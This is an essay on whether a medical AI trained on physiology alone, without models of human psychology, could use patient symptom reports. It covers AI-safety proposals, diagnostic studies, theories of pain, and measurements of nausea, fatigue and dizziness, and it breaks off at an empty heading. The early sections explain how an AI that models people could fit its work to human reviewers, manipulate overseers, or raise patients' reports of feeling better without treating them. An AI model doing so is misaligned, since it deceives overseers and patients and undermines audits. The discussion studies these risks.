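# Patient-Reported Symptoms in Medical AI Built on Physiology Alone

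## Why symptoms are a problem for medical AI without psychology

A physiology-only system is a medical AI trained to model the human body but kept from learning human psychology. The idea comes from AI safety research, where some people argue that a powerful system that didn't understand how people think would be less able to deceive or manipulate them. The idea is hard to apply in medicine because doctors learn about pain, nausea, fatigue and dizziness mainly by asking patients.

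In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 45-year-old woman tells her doctor that she has felt dizzy and sick on most days for four months. Her blood pressure, blood tests, hearing test and brain scan are all normal. She may still have a recognised illness, such as vestibular migraine (migraine whose attacks bring vertigo) or persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (a chronic disorder of unsteadiness). No single test confirms either illness, and without the symptoms she reported, her record would look like a healthy woman's.

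Her dizziness and nausea are symptoms, which are changes in bodily feeling or function that a patient notices and reports. She has no signs, which are evidence of illness that someone other than the patient can observe or measure, such as a fever or a heart murmur. When she tells the doctor "I feel dizzy most days", that sentence is a symptom report. It is distinct from the dizziness itself, because she could be dizzy and not mention it. A report can also be a number on a scale or a tick in a box.

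A patient representation is the set of facts, codes or learned numbers a system uses to describe one patient. It might hold the patient's age, her blood pressure and the entry "nausea: present", or it might hold the whole conversation word for word. A data filter is a procedure that removes chosen material from training data before a system learns from it. Developers of a physiology-only system would presumably filter out psychotherapy notes and novels, but it is much less obvious whether they should also filter out "nausea: present".

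### Why anyone would want an AI without human models

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, set out the case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). A human model is roughly a system's internal model of how people think, judge or behave, or of what they want. They worry most about models of approval. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the stand-ins people use to check for it, such as whether a proposal looks good after a limited inspection, and a human model captures the stand-ins.

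Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that audits are less reliable when an AI models humans. Suppose engineers ask a very capable AI to design a city's transit system. They test it on made-up city data first, and the designs look sensible. If the system has no model of people, it could not have aimed at looking sensible, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it does model people, it may have fitted the design partly to the reviewers. P(good | looks good) is therefore higher when the system's knowledge is about transit than when it is about reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant also explain this using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Human modeling raises the mutual information between the system's output and the human judgment used to check it, which makes the check less independent.

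Kumar and Garrabrant concede that removing human models does not remove the problem. Engineers who reject designs that look bad and then debug the system are repeatedly selecting for versions whose flaws they cannot see. They think this selection pressure is weaker because it acts between versions of the system rather than within the system's own search for an answer.

The audit argument is unusually strong in medicine. A doctor finds out whether a treatment for dizziness has worked by asking the patient whether she is less dizzy, so her report is both an input to the system and the audit of its work. A system with a good model of what makes patients answer "better" could improve their answers without treating the illness, and in a case like hers no scan would reveal the difference. A developer who deletes the reports to prevent this also loses the means of checking whether the treatment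 worked.

Bugs are another concern, because the resulting misbehavior can draw on any detailed information the system holds about people. The worst outcomes therefore seem more likely than with a system that knows only about puzzles or materials. Manipulation is a related risk, since a psychological model helps a system work out which mistakes its overseers will make and what they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant judge that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

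They also raise what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime, the mistreatment of sentient beings inside a computation. A detailed enough model of a person might have whatever makes people matter morally, including the capacity to suffer. They add that modeling agents may produce agent-like subsystems with their own aims, though they think this adds little risk.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system without human models is hard to put to good use, because people's preferences are the main source of information about what counts as useful. People leave things out when they write down an objective, and nobody knows how to automatically turn a vague request into a correct specification without modeling the person who made it. They also note that some tasks may call for copying human cognition, which would bring in human preferences in a form that is hard to separate out.

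The most important difficulty for medicine is what they call implicit human models. Even tasks that look independent of people reveal something about their human origins. A transit system's specification contains facts about its passengers, and abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them. A medical record reveals far more than a puzzle does, because clinicians write it about a person, often in that person's words.

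Kumar and Garrabrant argue that to the extent that human modeling is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and to the extent that it is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. On that view, a medical AI that picks up a rough psychology from its symptom data could be a poor compromise. They do not present their arguments as decisive.

### Two designs, and no medical version

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020), then also at MIRI, turned the argument into a design he calls STEM AI. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They use transparency tools to inspect what the model computes internally and make sure it doesn't involve anything outside those problems. Such a model should be far less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behavior.

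Hubinger lists several limits of STEM AI. A model that considers only its sandbox could still create other models that consider the world beyond it. STEM AI could not help align later AI systems with people, because its safety comes from not thinking about people. Restricting a system to STEM problems could also make it far less useful. Hubinger answers this last concern by pointing to protein folding, nanotechnology and curing major illnesses. Protein folding can be studied without patients' reports, but curing an illness requires them when doctors recognise the illness, and confirm that it has ended, by asking the patient.

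A looser design is the "behaviorist genie" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a site for explaining technical ideas, defines it as an AI that does not model minds in more detail than some permitted class of models allows. It may therefore represent people, but only in a simple way. The hope is that a system that understands material objects very well, and minds deliberately poorly, could still achieve something important.

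The entry sets demanding requirements for this. Developers would need a class of human models that are clearly not sapient, meaning too simple to be person-like minds. They would also need a reliable way to detect every attempt by the AI to model a human, including when it is modeling something else that humans partly affect. A symptom report falls under the second requirement, because the woman's "most days" depends on how she counts days and what she thinks is worth mentioning, as well as on her inner ear or her brain. A behaviorist genie could perhaps use only a crude permitted model, in which people say they are nauseated when they are nauseated.

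A commenter on the entry argues that people would be unlikely to give up so much usefulness for safety, and that a system that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will cause harm some other way. The second argument seems strong against relying on the system's ignorance alone, but weaker against using that ignorance as one precaution among several.

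Nobody seems to have built or proposed a medical version of either design. The nearest thing is *Physiology at the heart of AI safety*, a policy report from Britain's Physiological Society. It recommends using physiology as a "guardrail" for health AI, so that models do not rely on correlations that make no physiological sense, but it does not suggest removing psychology. Developers of diagnostic AI have meanwhile moved in the opposite direction by building systems that interview patients.

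### How much diagnosis rests on what patients say

In the classic study, *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975), physicians in a general medical clinic wrote down a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history, and again after examining the patient. Two months later they compared these with the accepted diagnosis. The letter and history had been enough to reach that diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. The examination helped in seven, and laboratory tests in another seven. In eight patients the history provided almost no useful information. Examination led to a diagnosis in two of those and a laboratory test in one, while the other five still had no definite organic cause at the final review.

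The 82.5 percent figure somewhat overstates how often the history determines the diagnosis. Hampton and colleagues left out 40 patients who came with a diagnosis of high blood pressure, because a sign had already settled their cases. If those patients are included and none is counted as a success for the history, the share falls to 66 of 120, or 55 percent. The referring doctor's diagnosis also remained unchanged in 37 of the original 80 patients, and that doctor may have examined the patient. Hampton and colleagues warned against applying the result elsewhere, especially to emergencies. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination* (Benseñor, 2003) compared the result with two later studies, in which the history determined 56 percent of diagnoses among 630 patients and 76 percent in an American outpatient unit.

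Research with language models has had similar results. The study closest to the case of the woman with dizziness is *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics* (2026), by Huawei Li and colleagues. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 question patients with vertigo or dizziness at five Chinese centers. A nurse read the questions aloud and typed in the answers, and the model received no examination findings or test results. Its diagnosis matched the specialist's in 140 of 176 patients, about 80 percent. It did best on benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, brief spinning triggered by changes in head position (43 of 44), and much worse on persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (19 of 28). The team had excluded 14 patients whose diagnosis remained uncertain, which probably raised the model's score.

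This agreement is partly circular. Huawei Li and colleagues call vestibular migraine and persistent postural-perceptual dizziness "biomarker-free", and the specialist also relies on the patient's story to diagnose them. Agreement may then show only that the model and the doctor reasoned from the same account, so it is weaker evidence that the model was right. The specialist's reliance on that account also makes it harder to see how anyone could reach these diagnoses with no report at all.

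*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system on a broader group at a Boston primary care clinic. Patients described their complaint in a text chat before an urgent care visit. Among 98 patients, AMIE ranked the eventual diagnosis first for 55 and included it on its list for 88. The team had excluded mental-health complaints, but one patient got through with a complaint on the chart that did not match what the patient wanted to discuss. This is only one case, but a physiology-only system would face the same problem of sorting out mental-health complaints in every record it learned from.

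None of these studies directly compares what patients say with measurements. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) come closer in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks*. They trained simple classifiers on hospital records of emergency admissions to pick the diagnosis from 50 groups. The written history gave the right group in 55.9 percent of cases, compared with 40.0 percent for all the examination results. But doctors wrote those histories at discharge, when they already knew the diagnosis, and over 40 percent of the histories mentioned a procedure the patient had undergone. Perhaps more telling, the chief complaint alone, usually a few words, gave the right group in about 37 percent of cases, nearly as often as all the examination results.

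Which information a model needs most appears to depend on the cases chosen. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, deleted one category of information at a time from written exam questions. On MedQA, a set based on the American licensing exam, models now a generation or more old lost the most accuracy without examination findings and laboratory results. On the harder Medbullets set, they lost the most without the patient's history.

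Newer models still depend on asking for information. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 published cases into simulated encounters, each with a script of what the patient could plausibly report and a separate register of examination and test results. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed 83.9 percent of cases correctly or partly correctly from the full file, but 47.4 percent when it had to ask for everything itself. All seven models lost between 25 and 37 percentage points. The loss includes the effect of tests the models failed to order as well as questions they failed to ask, so it does not isolate the value of symptoms. The study also left out patients who could not speak, such as those in a coma, whom doctors treat every day using information from relatives, old records and measurements.

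A history covers past illnesses, medicines and family as well as symptoms, and a physiology-only system could keep much of that other information. The figures above are therefore better read as an upper limit on what symptom reports contribute in an ordinary clinic. Their contribution would be large even well below that limit, and they provide nearly all the evidence for the woman with normal tests.

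### Three claims in conflict

The difficulty comes down to three claims, each of which has something going for it.

1. Symptom reports are reports of mental states.
2. A physiology-only system excludes mental-state content.
3. Useful medicine needs symptom reports.

These claims cannot all be true if a physiology-only system is to practise useful medicine. The conflict also depends on the assumption that a system which takes in a report of a mental state thereby takes in mental-state content.

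One response is to deny that symptom reports are about mental states. On some philosophical accounts of pain, a person who reports a pain in the foot is describing the foot. Another response is to narrow the exclusion of psychology. It could cover beliefs, wants and perhaps emotions but allow bare sensations, or it could allow simple models of people, as the behaviorist genie proposal does. Developers would then need a data filter that can distinguish what is allowed from what is excluded. Someone more optimistic about instruments may deny that medicine needs symptom reports and expect measurements of the body to replace them.

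One can also keep all three claims and dispute the unstated step. A system might treat "nausea: present" like a thermometer reading, as a signal that goes along with certain diseases, without ever representing the person who reported it. Or one could accept the conflict and conclude that physiology-only systems should stick to proteins and cells, and leave patients like this one to doctors or to AI systems that do model people.

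## Whether pain is an experience or a condition of the body

The claim that symptom reports describe mental states seems strongest for pain. Pain scientists officially define pain as an experience, and most philosophers agree. But people also say they have a pain in the foot, much as they might say they have a splinter there, and it seems odd to locate a mental state in a foot. If a report of pain is about the foot itself, a physiology-only system could presumably record it as a fact about the body, alongside X-ray findings.

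### The official definition

In 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition of pain to "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ..." The 1979 version began the same way but ended "or described in terms of such damage". Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* that the old ending seemed to require speech, a problem for newborn babies, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals.

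The task force first tried "perceived as such damage". The philosopher Murat Aydede criticised that wording, and members came to fear that it would exclude the same groups. They then consulted Peter Singer and two other philosophers, who replied that the 1979 definition confused being in pain with how anyone can tell that someone is in pain. A public draft in 2019 called pain "aversive" and "typically caused by" tissue injury. Of the 808 people who responded, 41.7 percent were satisfied and 41.5 percent dissatisfied. The task force went back to "unpleasant", which more people understand, and to "associated with", which does not imply that damage causes the pain.

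The notes to the definition distinguish pain from nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli. Nerve endings in a burnt finger can fire while a person under general anaesthetic feels nothing. Pain can also occur in healthy tissue, as when a compressed nerve root in the back causes pain in the foot. In osteoarthritis of the knee, the damage on a scan often does not match the pain patients report. The task force therefore wrote that nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. It softened a stronger draft because some patterns of brain activity may predict pain better than nociception does.

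According to another note, "a person's report of an experience as pain should be respected." This is weaker than the 1979 note, under which people should accept such a report as pain. Raja and colleagues' reason for deferring to the patient is partly political. Doctors, lawyers, drug companies and governments have all claimed the authority to judge who is in pain, and the task force preferred to define pain from the standpoint of the person who has it. There is also a practical reason. If nerve activity cannot show whether someone is in pain, the patient's word is often the best evidence available. According to the notes, words are only one way of expressing pain, and someone who cannot speak may still be in pain.

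The 1979 note called pain "always a psychological state". The task force removed that phrase and replaced "subjective", which many respondents thought made pain sound unreal, with "personal". The definition still describes pain as a partly emotional experience, so it supports the claim that someone who reports pain is reporting a mental state.

Critics have objected to the definition for opposite reasons. According to the supplement to *The revised International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain*, some respondents to the consultation complained that "resembling" would let a doctor decide whether someone's pain resembled the effects of an injury. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Milton Cohen (a co-author of the 2020 paper), Weisman and Quintner complain that the doctor has too little say. They imagine a patient who feels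 as if there is a knife in his back, and a doctor who can find no damage there. They argue that, under the definition, the patient is right to call this pain and the doctor is right to say that the required link with damage is missing.

They find the same conflict in nociplastic pain, a category for pain from altered nociception without clear evidence of tissue damage or nerve disease. They propose defining pain as an experience "contingent on nociception" and widening the definition of nociception to include the immune system's role in it. The clinician would then judge whether nociception was present. A clinician who found none would still respect the patient's distress but would look for another explanation for it.

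The charge of contradiction seems overstated. The definition joins its two conditions with "or", so an experience that merely resembles the effects of damage satisfies it. In *Defending the IASP Definition of Pain*, Aydede similarly argued that most earlier objections to the 1979 wording rested on misunderstandings or uncharitable readings. Cohen and colleagues have a stronger objection, which is that the definition leaves no way to say that a reported pain is not pain. Their alternative would appeal to anyone who wanted to tie pain to physiology, but they do not name a test that a doctor could use to detect nociception in the difficult cases. They also hold that nociception is necessary for pain but not sufficient, so even a system that measured it perfectly could not be used to tell, from that measurement alone, who was in pain.

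### The case for experience

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pain*, Aydede sets out the argument for treating pain as an experience. Suppose John has an excruciating pain in his thigh, and that this pain is a physical condition of the thigh, such as a torn muscle.

1. In that case John is in pain for as long as he has the torn muscle, even under a perfect anaesthetic. And if he feels the same agony in a healthy thigh, he is not in pain.
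2. Both of those results are false.
3. So the pain is not the torn muscle. It goes with what John feels, which makes it an experience.
4. An experience exists only while someone is having it, so there is no unfelt pain.

Aydede also points out that a man who says he sees a dark patch on his hand will take it back if he learns he was hallucinating, but a man who says he feels a sharp pain in his hand won't take it back when a doctor tells him the hand is healthy. His report of pain can still be true, so it was apparently never a claim about the physical state of the hand. Saul Kripke put the underlying idea strongly when he said that anyone in a state that feels exactly like pain is in pain.

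The best objection to the view that pain is an experience is that experiences are in the brain, if they are anywhere, yet a person who says the pain is in his hand seems to make sense. David Armstrong and George Pitcher answered that a pain experience represents damage, roughly as a visual experience represents an apple on a table. On their view, the hand is where the damage appears to be, and the pain is real even if the hand is undamaged.

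That answer runs into what Aydede calls the problem of focus. People who see an apple talk about the apple and rarely mention seeing it. If feeling pain were a way of perceiving damage, we would expect people to talk about the damage, but on Aydede's account they report the experience. Armstrong and Pitcher thought pain draws attention to itself because it is so unpleasant. This may be right for pain, but it is a poor explanation for tickles and tingles, which people still report as feelings even when they are neutral. The problem counts against treating pain as perception more than against treating it as an experience.

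Premise 2 is more vulnerable. Aydede supports it by appealing to the ordinary concept of pain, and researchers can check whether ordinary people would agree about John.

### The case for a bodily condition

The rival account takes "a pain in my foot" at face value.

1. People place pains in parts of the body and call them sharp, throbbing or spreading, as if describing something they perceive.
2. Whatever a person perceives can also go unnoticed, and can seem different from how it is.
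3. People allow this for pains. They say that a pain woke them up, or that they forgot about a headache during a film.
4. So a pain is a condition of a body part, and to feel it is to perceive that condition.

Christopher Hill, who named the conflict between the two accounts the paradox of pain, is one of the few philosophers to have identified pain with bodily damage. But he doubted that most people believe in unfelt pain. He imagined an injured soldier who has a severe pain but sincerely denies it, because a fault in his brain keeps the pain from reaching consciousness. The people Hill asked about this case dismissed it as absurd. According to *Pain Paradox and Polysemy*, Hill's remedy is to replace the everyday concept of pain with two new ones, "peripheral pain" for the condition of the body and "central state pain" for the mental state.

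Reuter and Sytsma (2018) put such cases to far more people in *Unfelt pain*, which reports 17 studies of over 1,600 native English speakers with at most minimal training in philosophy. In one story, Sally burns her hand at a factory and takes a painkiller at the hospital. When the doctor presses the hand, she shrugs and says it doesn't hurt. The next morning the pill has worn off, and she shouts "Ouch!" Participants had to say whether there was a pain in her injured hand during the first examination, even though she didn't feel it.

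| Case | Participants | Share who accepted an unfelt pain |
|---|---|---|
| An injured patient absorbed in a film, book or conversation | 31 | 90.3% |
| Sally's hand after the painkiller | 67 | 67.2% |
| George Orwell's account of a war wound that hurt only later | 47 | 83.0% |
| Soldiers who feel their injuries only after the battle | 57 | 70.2% |
| A soldier who dies before he feels anything | 97 | 67.0% |
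| "Is it possible to have a pain that is not felt?" | 64 | 60.9% |

The question about Sally may have suggested that there was a pain for her to miss. Reuter and Sytsma reworded it twice, and the share was still 62.5 percent with one wording and 70.5 percent with the other. The results were less clear when they asked whether all, most, some or no pains are felt. "All" was the most common answer, at 46.1 percent. They suspected that people took "felt" to mean "felt at some point", so they asked a new group how much of the time a person with a pain feels it. Only 8.5 percent answered "all of the time".

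These results count against defending premise 2 of the experience argument as common sense. They are weaker evidence that people think of pain as a condition of the body, because an unfelt pain could also be an unconscious mental state. Reuter and Sytsma acknowledge this, but they think the bodily reading is simpler and note that most participants placed Sally's pain in her hand. In *The History of the Concept of Pain*, Goldberg, Reuter and Sytsma (2022) go further and argue that experts no longer understand pain the way everyone else does.

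In *Is the folk concept of pain polyeidic?*, Borg, Harrison and colleagues (2020) reply that the everyday concept of pain is what they call "polyeidic", meaning that it has several strands and different situations can bring out different ones. The surveys that favour the bodily account ask about burns, wounds and stubbed toes, where the injury is obvious. People with fibromyalgia, a chronic condition, may have pain that moves around or has no particular location, and they might well answer differently. Some earlier surveys also asked whether a pain was "in the mind", which many people would take to mean that the patient was making it up.

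Borg and colleagues also examine an earlier study in which Sytsma asked people whether two runners in a three-legged race had the same pain or different pains after they hit the same stone and each hurt his own leg. On a scale from 1 for "clearly same pain" to 7 for "clearly different pains", the average answer was 5.4. If people were counting injured legs, it should have been close to 7. Borg's team also wrote stories in which conjoined twins injure a shared leg and only one of them says it hurts, or a skater damages her wrist and never feels it. Their early findings suggested that people can also think of pain as a mental state.

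Borg's group seems to have the stronger argument. Reuter and Sytsma have shown that many people can think of pain as something in the body, but not that they think of it only in that way. Liu (2023), in *The Polysemy View of Pain*, offers a neater version of the mixed view, in which words such as "ache" and "hurt" have two related senses, one for a mental state and one for a bodily state. If Liu is right, a developer can't tell from the words "my hand hurts" whether a record contains psychological information.

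### The case for expression

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether "it hurts" describes anything. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he suggests that when a child gets hurt and cries, adults teach the child exclamations and later sentences to use instead. On this view, "the verbal expression of pain replaces crying and does not describe it." A cry does not describe an inner object, so a sentence that replaces it need not describe one either. This would explain why, as with a groan, nobody asks a patient what evidence she has that it hurts.

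Wittgenstein supports this with a story about a community in which everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes could hold different things, or nothing, without changing how people use the word, so the contents play no part in what it means. If "pain" were the name of a private object, that object would also be irrelevant to the word's meaning. Wittgenstein denied that this made pain unreal. He introduced the idea about crying as one possibility, and scholars disagree about how far he meant it as a theory.

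The expressive account has trouble with sentences such as "if it hurts tonight, I'll take a tablet" and "it hurt less yesterday", because a groan can't be conditional or in the past tense. Peter Geach made the best-known objection of this kind, against theories on which moral statements merely express attitudes. Dorit Bar-On replies in *Speaking My Mind* (2004) that the act of saying "it hurts" can express pain as directly as a groan does, while the sentence itself is still true or false. This is plausible, but accepting it means accepting much of what the expressive account denied, because a sentence that is true only when the speaker is in pain does describe the speaker. The expressive account is also least convincing for the kind of report doctors mostly rely on. It is hard to interpret the woman with dizziness as crying out when she says that she has felt sick on most days for four months,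 because she is summarising her past.

### Four hard cases

**Injury without pain.** A sniper wounded Orwell in the Spanish Civil War, and his arm began to hurt only some time later. On the experience account, he was injured but not in pain until then, while on the bodily account the pain may have been there all along. If Sally's pain was a condition of her hand, the pill only stopped her from feeling it, so a drug trial's successes would include people who were still in pain. The expressive account has a different problem, since a soldier who feels nothing and a soldier who hides his pain may behave the same way. We can tell them apart by what they would say if they spoke freely, but it is natural to think they would say different things because they feel different things.

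Some people who have lost a foot have phantom limb pain, which they feel where the foot used to be. The experience account easily explains this as real pain that misrepresents the body. The bodily account can't locate the pain in the foot, because the foot is gone. Its defenders could place the pain in the damaged nerves of the stump and say that the patient misjudges where it is, or they could call it a hallucination of pain. Ordinary people may be surprisingly willing to accept the second answer. In an earlier survey that Borg and colleagues describe, 64.5 percent agreed that a woman on a trial drug might have merely hallucinated a pain in her ankle. But an amputee who hallucinates pain needs treatment just as much as one who is really in pain, so the distinction would not matter in a clinic. The expressive account has little difficulty with phantom limb pain, because the patient winces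 and complains like anyone else.

**Referred pain.** Damage to the heart can produce pain in the arm. The experience account treats this as it treats phantom pain. Defenders of the bodily account have left open whether the pain is in the arm, or is in the heart and merely seems to be in the arm. Reuter and Sytsma review a survey in which large majorities of both Americans and South Koreans placed referred pain somewhere in the body, either where the person felt it or where the damage was. A medical record has to keep the place the patient pointed to, even if the pain is not there, because pain in the arm is a clue to heart disease. A system that changed the entry to "pain in the heart" would destroy that clue.

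People with pain asymbolia, a rare syndrome that usually follows brain damage, recognise pain but do not mind it. They insist that pinpricks, small cuts and burns cause them pain, but they show none of the usual distress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they differ from people born insensitive to pain, who report none. They also differ from patients on morphine, who may stop caring about a chronic pain but still react to a sudden one.

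Asymbolia is a problem for the IASP definition, which includes unpleasantness. Daniel Dennett used similar cases to argue that the ordinary concept of pain is incoherent, because it implies both that pain is essentially awful and that people cannot be wrong about whether they are in pain. A milder response is that pain is normally unpleasant and these patients are exceptions, which preserves the experience account with a one-word change to the definition. Asymbolia is easier to explain on the bodily account, since a person can notice damage without being bothered by it. It is hardest to explain on the expressive account, in which the word "pain" replaced crying and flinching, because these patients use the word without that behavior and doctors still understand them.

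Overall, the account of pain as an experience fits the cases best, and phantom limb pain is the strongest objection to the account of pain as a condition of the body. None of the three accounts is so clearly right that a developer could simply base a system on it.

### What a physiology-only system could store

Suppose a patient's record contains the entry "burning pain, right hand, 6 out of 10". If pain is an experience, this entry describes one, even though the patient's own words are gone, and developers who wanted to exclude all mental content would have to delete it. If they excluded only beliefs and wants, they could keep the place, quality and strength of the pain and drop any belief the patient had about its cause. Excluding emotions as well would be harder, because the IASP definition makes emotion part of pain.

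If pain is a condition of the body, the system may store a patient's report of pain in the hand as a fact about the hand, no more psychological than a blood pressure reading. But patients can fail to notice a pain that is there or feel it in the wrong place. When a patient stops reporting pain, the system would need some way to tell whether the hand has healed or the patient has taken a painkiller or become absorbed in a film, and distraction is psychological.

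On the expressive account, the system may store behavior, such as that the patient pulled her hand away and said "it hurts" when the doctor pressed it. The entry contains nothing about her inner life, but it is the kind of data that should most worry anyone who accepts Kumar and Garrabrant's argument against human models. A system could use millions of records of what people say, and what was happening when they said it, to learn how to get them to say something else.

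The bodily and expressive accounts weaken the claim that symptom reports are reports of mental states. On the bodily account, a sentence about pain can be about a hand, and on the expressive account, it need not be about anything. If either is right, there is less conflict between useful medicine and the exclusion of psychology. But the developers would still need the patient's report. If pain is a condition of the hand, the patient can feel it but a doctor often cannot find it, and if "it hurts" is a kind of cry, the doctor still has to hear it. Singer and the other philosophers urged the task force to recognize that a theory of what pain is does not provide another way to tell who has it.

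The bodily account also helps least with the woman whose tests were all normal. Raja and colleagues kept tissue damage in the definition partly to separate pain from other unpleasant experiences, such as nausea, itch and dizziness. People don't speak of a dizziness in the ear the way they speak of a pain in the foot. When a dizzy person feels the room spinning, it isn't, and there may be no damage for her to perceive. Her report is much easier to understand as a description of how things feel to her.

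## How far measurements can replace reports of pain, nausea, fatigue and dizziness

Doctors can measure many signs that tend to accompany a symptom, such as vomiting or low blood oxygen, but patients often have the sign without the symptom or the reverse. This is a problem for the simplest way to resolve the conflict, which would be to delete symptom reports and train a physiology-only system on blood tests, scans and recordings of movement. Developers would then never have to decide whether "I feel sick" is a statement about the mind, but they would need measurements that rise and fall with what the patient feels.

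### Nausea and vomiting

Gastroenterologists usually define nausea as the unpleasant feeling that one is about to vomit, and vomiting as the forceful emptying of the stomach through the mouth. Vomiting is a sign, because an observer can count how often a patient vomits. Nausea and vomiting can each occur without the other. Many women feel nauseated for weeks in early pregnancy and never vomit. Raised pressure inside the skull can make someone vomit with little nausea beforehand.

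Cancer trials offer the best comparison of vomiting and nausea, because researchers recorded both in the same patients. These trials usually count a treatment as a success if the patient neither vomits nor needs extra anti-sickness medicine. In 2005, David Warr and colleagues reported a trial of the drug aprepitant in patients having chemotherapy for breast cancer. Over five days, 76 percent of those on aprepitant did not vomit, compared with 59 percent on standard treatment. The two groups did not differ significantly in nausea.

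In 2016, Rudolph Navari and colleagues tested olanzapine against placebo in 380 patients who were already taking other anti-sickness drugs. Over five days, 64 percent of patients on olanzapine neither vomited nor needed extra medicine, compared with 41 percent on placebo. Only 37 percent had no nausea, compared with 22 percent on placebo. So at least 27 of every 100 patients on olanzapine felt sick without vomiting or taking extra medicine. A system trained only on records of vomiting and prescriptions would classify all of them as free of nausea.

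This gap may be partly due to the habit of counting vomiting. Researchers developed several of the main anti-sickness drugs by counting how often ferrets retched and vomited, since a ferret can't say whether it feels sick, and later trials in people also judged the drugs mainly on vomiting. Drugs selected this way may work better against vomiting than against nausea, though nausea may also be harder to treat. Researchers have also looked for more direct measures of nausea, including the stomach's electrical rhythm and blood levels of the hormone vasopressin, but doctors don't use either to find out how sick a patient feels.

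### Fatigue and loss of performance

Fatigue has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In 2013, the neurologist Benzi Kluger and colleagues proposed separating perceived fatigue, which includes feelings of weariness, exhaustion and growing effort, from fatigability, which is a measurable decline in performance over time. A researcher can measure fatigability by recording how quickly someone's grip weakens as they repeatedly squeeze a handle, but the person can feel exhausted before the test begins.

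In 2017, James Loy and colleagues combined studies of people with multiple sclerosis, who often have fatigue, and found a correlation of about 0.31 between perceived fatigue and fatigability. This means the two measures share only about 10 percent of their variation (0.31 squared). Some of the mismatch is probably due to timing, because a fatigue questionnaire often asks about the past few weeks, while a grip test of fatigability takes minutes. Even so, a developer who replaced the questionnaire with the grip test would lose most of what the questionnaire recorded.

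Brain scans do a little better than chance at identifying people with illnesses in which fatigue is prominent. Fillingim, Tanguay-Sabourin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions*, used patterns of connected activity in the brain to identify people with chronic fatigue syndrome, fibromyalgia or widespread pain. Their models had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.64 and 0.66. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Doctors diagnose chronic fatigue syndrome largely from what patients tell them, so the diagnoses the model learned from already depended on reports of fatigue.

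### Dizziness and tests of balance

The Bárány Society, an international research body for balance disorders, published standard definitions of vertigo, dizziness and unsteadiness in 2009. As *Vestibular Disorders* (2019) summarises them, vertigo is a false or distorted sensation that oneself or one's surroundings are moving, dizziness is a sensation of disturbed spatial orientation without false motion, and unsteadiness is a feeling of instability while sitting, standing or walking. All three are defined by what the person feels. Medical usage is much looser. For example, the grading system that cancer researchers use for side effects puts vertigo and lightheadedness together under "dizziness".

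Patients have trouble telling types of dizziness apart. In *Imprecision in patient reports of dizziness symptom quality*, Newman-Toker and colleagues (2007) interviewed 872 emergency patients who had been dizzy recently or bothered by dizziness in the past. When given a list of types of dizziness, 62 percent of patients chose more than one. When asked to pick the single best description, 52 percent changed their answer about six minutes later. Of 218 patients who had not mentioned spinning or motion in answer to three earlier questions, 70 percent reported it when asked directly.

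But the same patients were clear and consistent about how long their dizziness lasted and what set it off. Doctors traditionally asked first what the dizziness felt like, because they thought spinning pointed to the inner ear and faintness to the heart. *Vestibular Disorders* recommends starting with timing and triggers instead. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to store as little psychology as possible, because an entry such as "lasts 20 seconds, starts on rolling over in bed" reveals little about the patient's inner life and seems more useful than a description of the sensation. The entry is still a report, though, since only the patient can tell when the dizziness starts and stops.

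Dizziness accounts for about 3.5 percent of emergency visits, according to *The epidemiology and clinical presentation of acute vestibular syndromes*. The closest measurements of it are tests of eye movement. The balance organs help to steady the eyes, so a fault in them often causes nystagmus, an involuntary jerking of the eyes that a doctor can see. For patients whose dizziness came on suddenly and has lasted more than a day, the most useful test is a three-part bedside examination called HINTS. *Vestibular Disorders* reports that it detects 96.5 percent of strokes in these patients. Brain scans in the first day or two miss about 20 percent. HINTS is therefore better at detecting stroke in these patients than either an early scan or the patient's own description.

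A doctor needs the patient's history to choose a test for dizziness. HINTS is unreliable for dizziness that comes and goes. The Dix–Hallpike manoeuvre, in which the doctor quickly lowers the patient onto her back with her head turned, is meant for brief dizziness set off by a change of position. In someone who is dizzy all the time, it can make the dizziness worse, which can be mistaken for a positive result. Without the history, a system would often be unable to interpret the eye recordings.

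These tests would also be of little help to the woman who has been dizzy for four months. Persistent postural-perceptual dizziness has no typical eye-movement findings, and people with vestibular migraine often have normal eye movements between attacks. Tests can also find damage in people who report no symptoms. *Vestibulotoxicity Associated With Platinum-Based Chemotherapy in Survivors of Cancer* reviews research on cancer drugs that can damage the balance organs, and it includes four studies in which tests found some damage but no patient reported symptoms. Most of the studies in the review did not describe how they asked about symptoms, so some patients may have felt dizzy but had no chance to say so.

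### Breathlessness, lung function and blood oxygen

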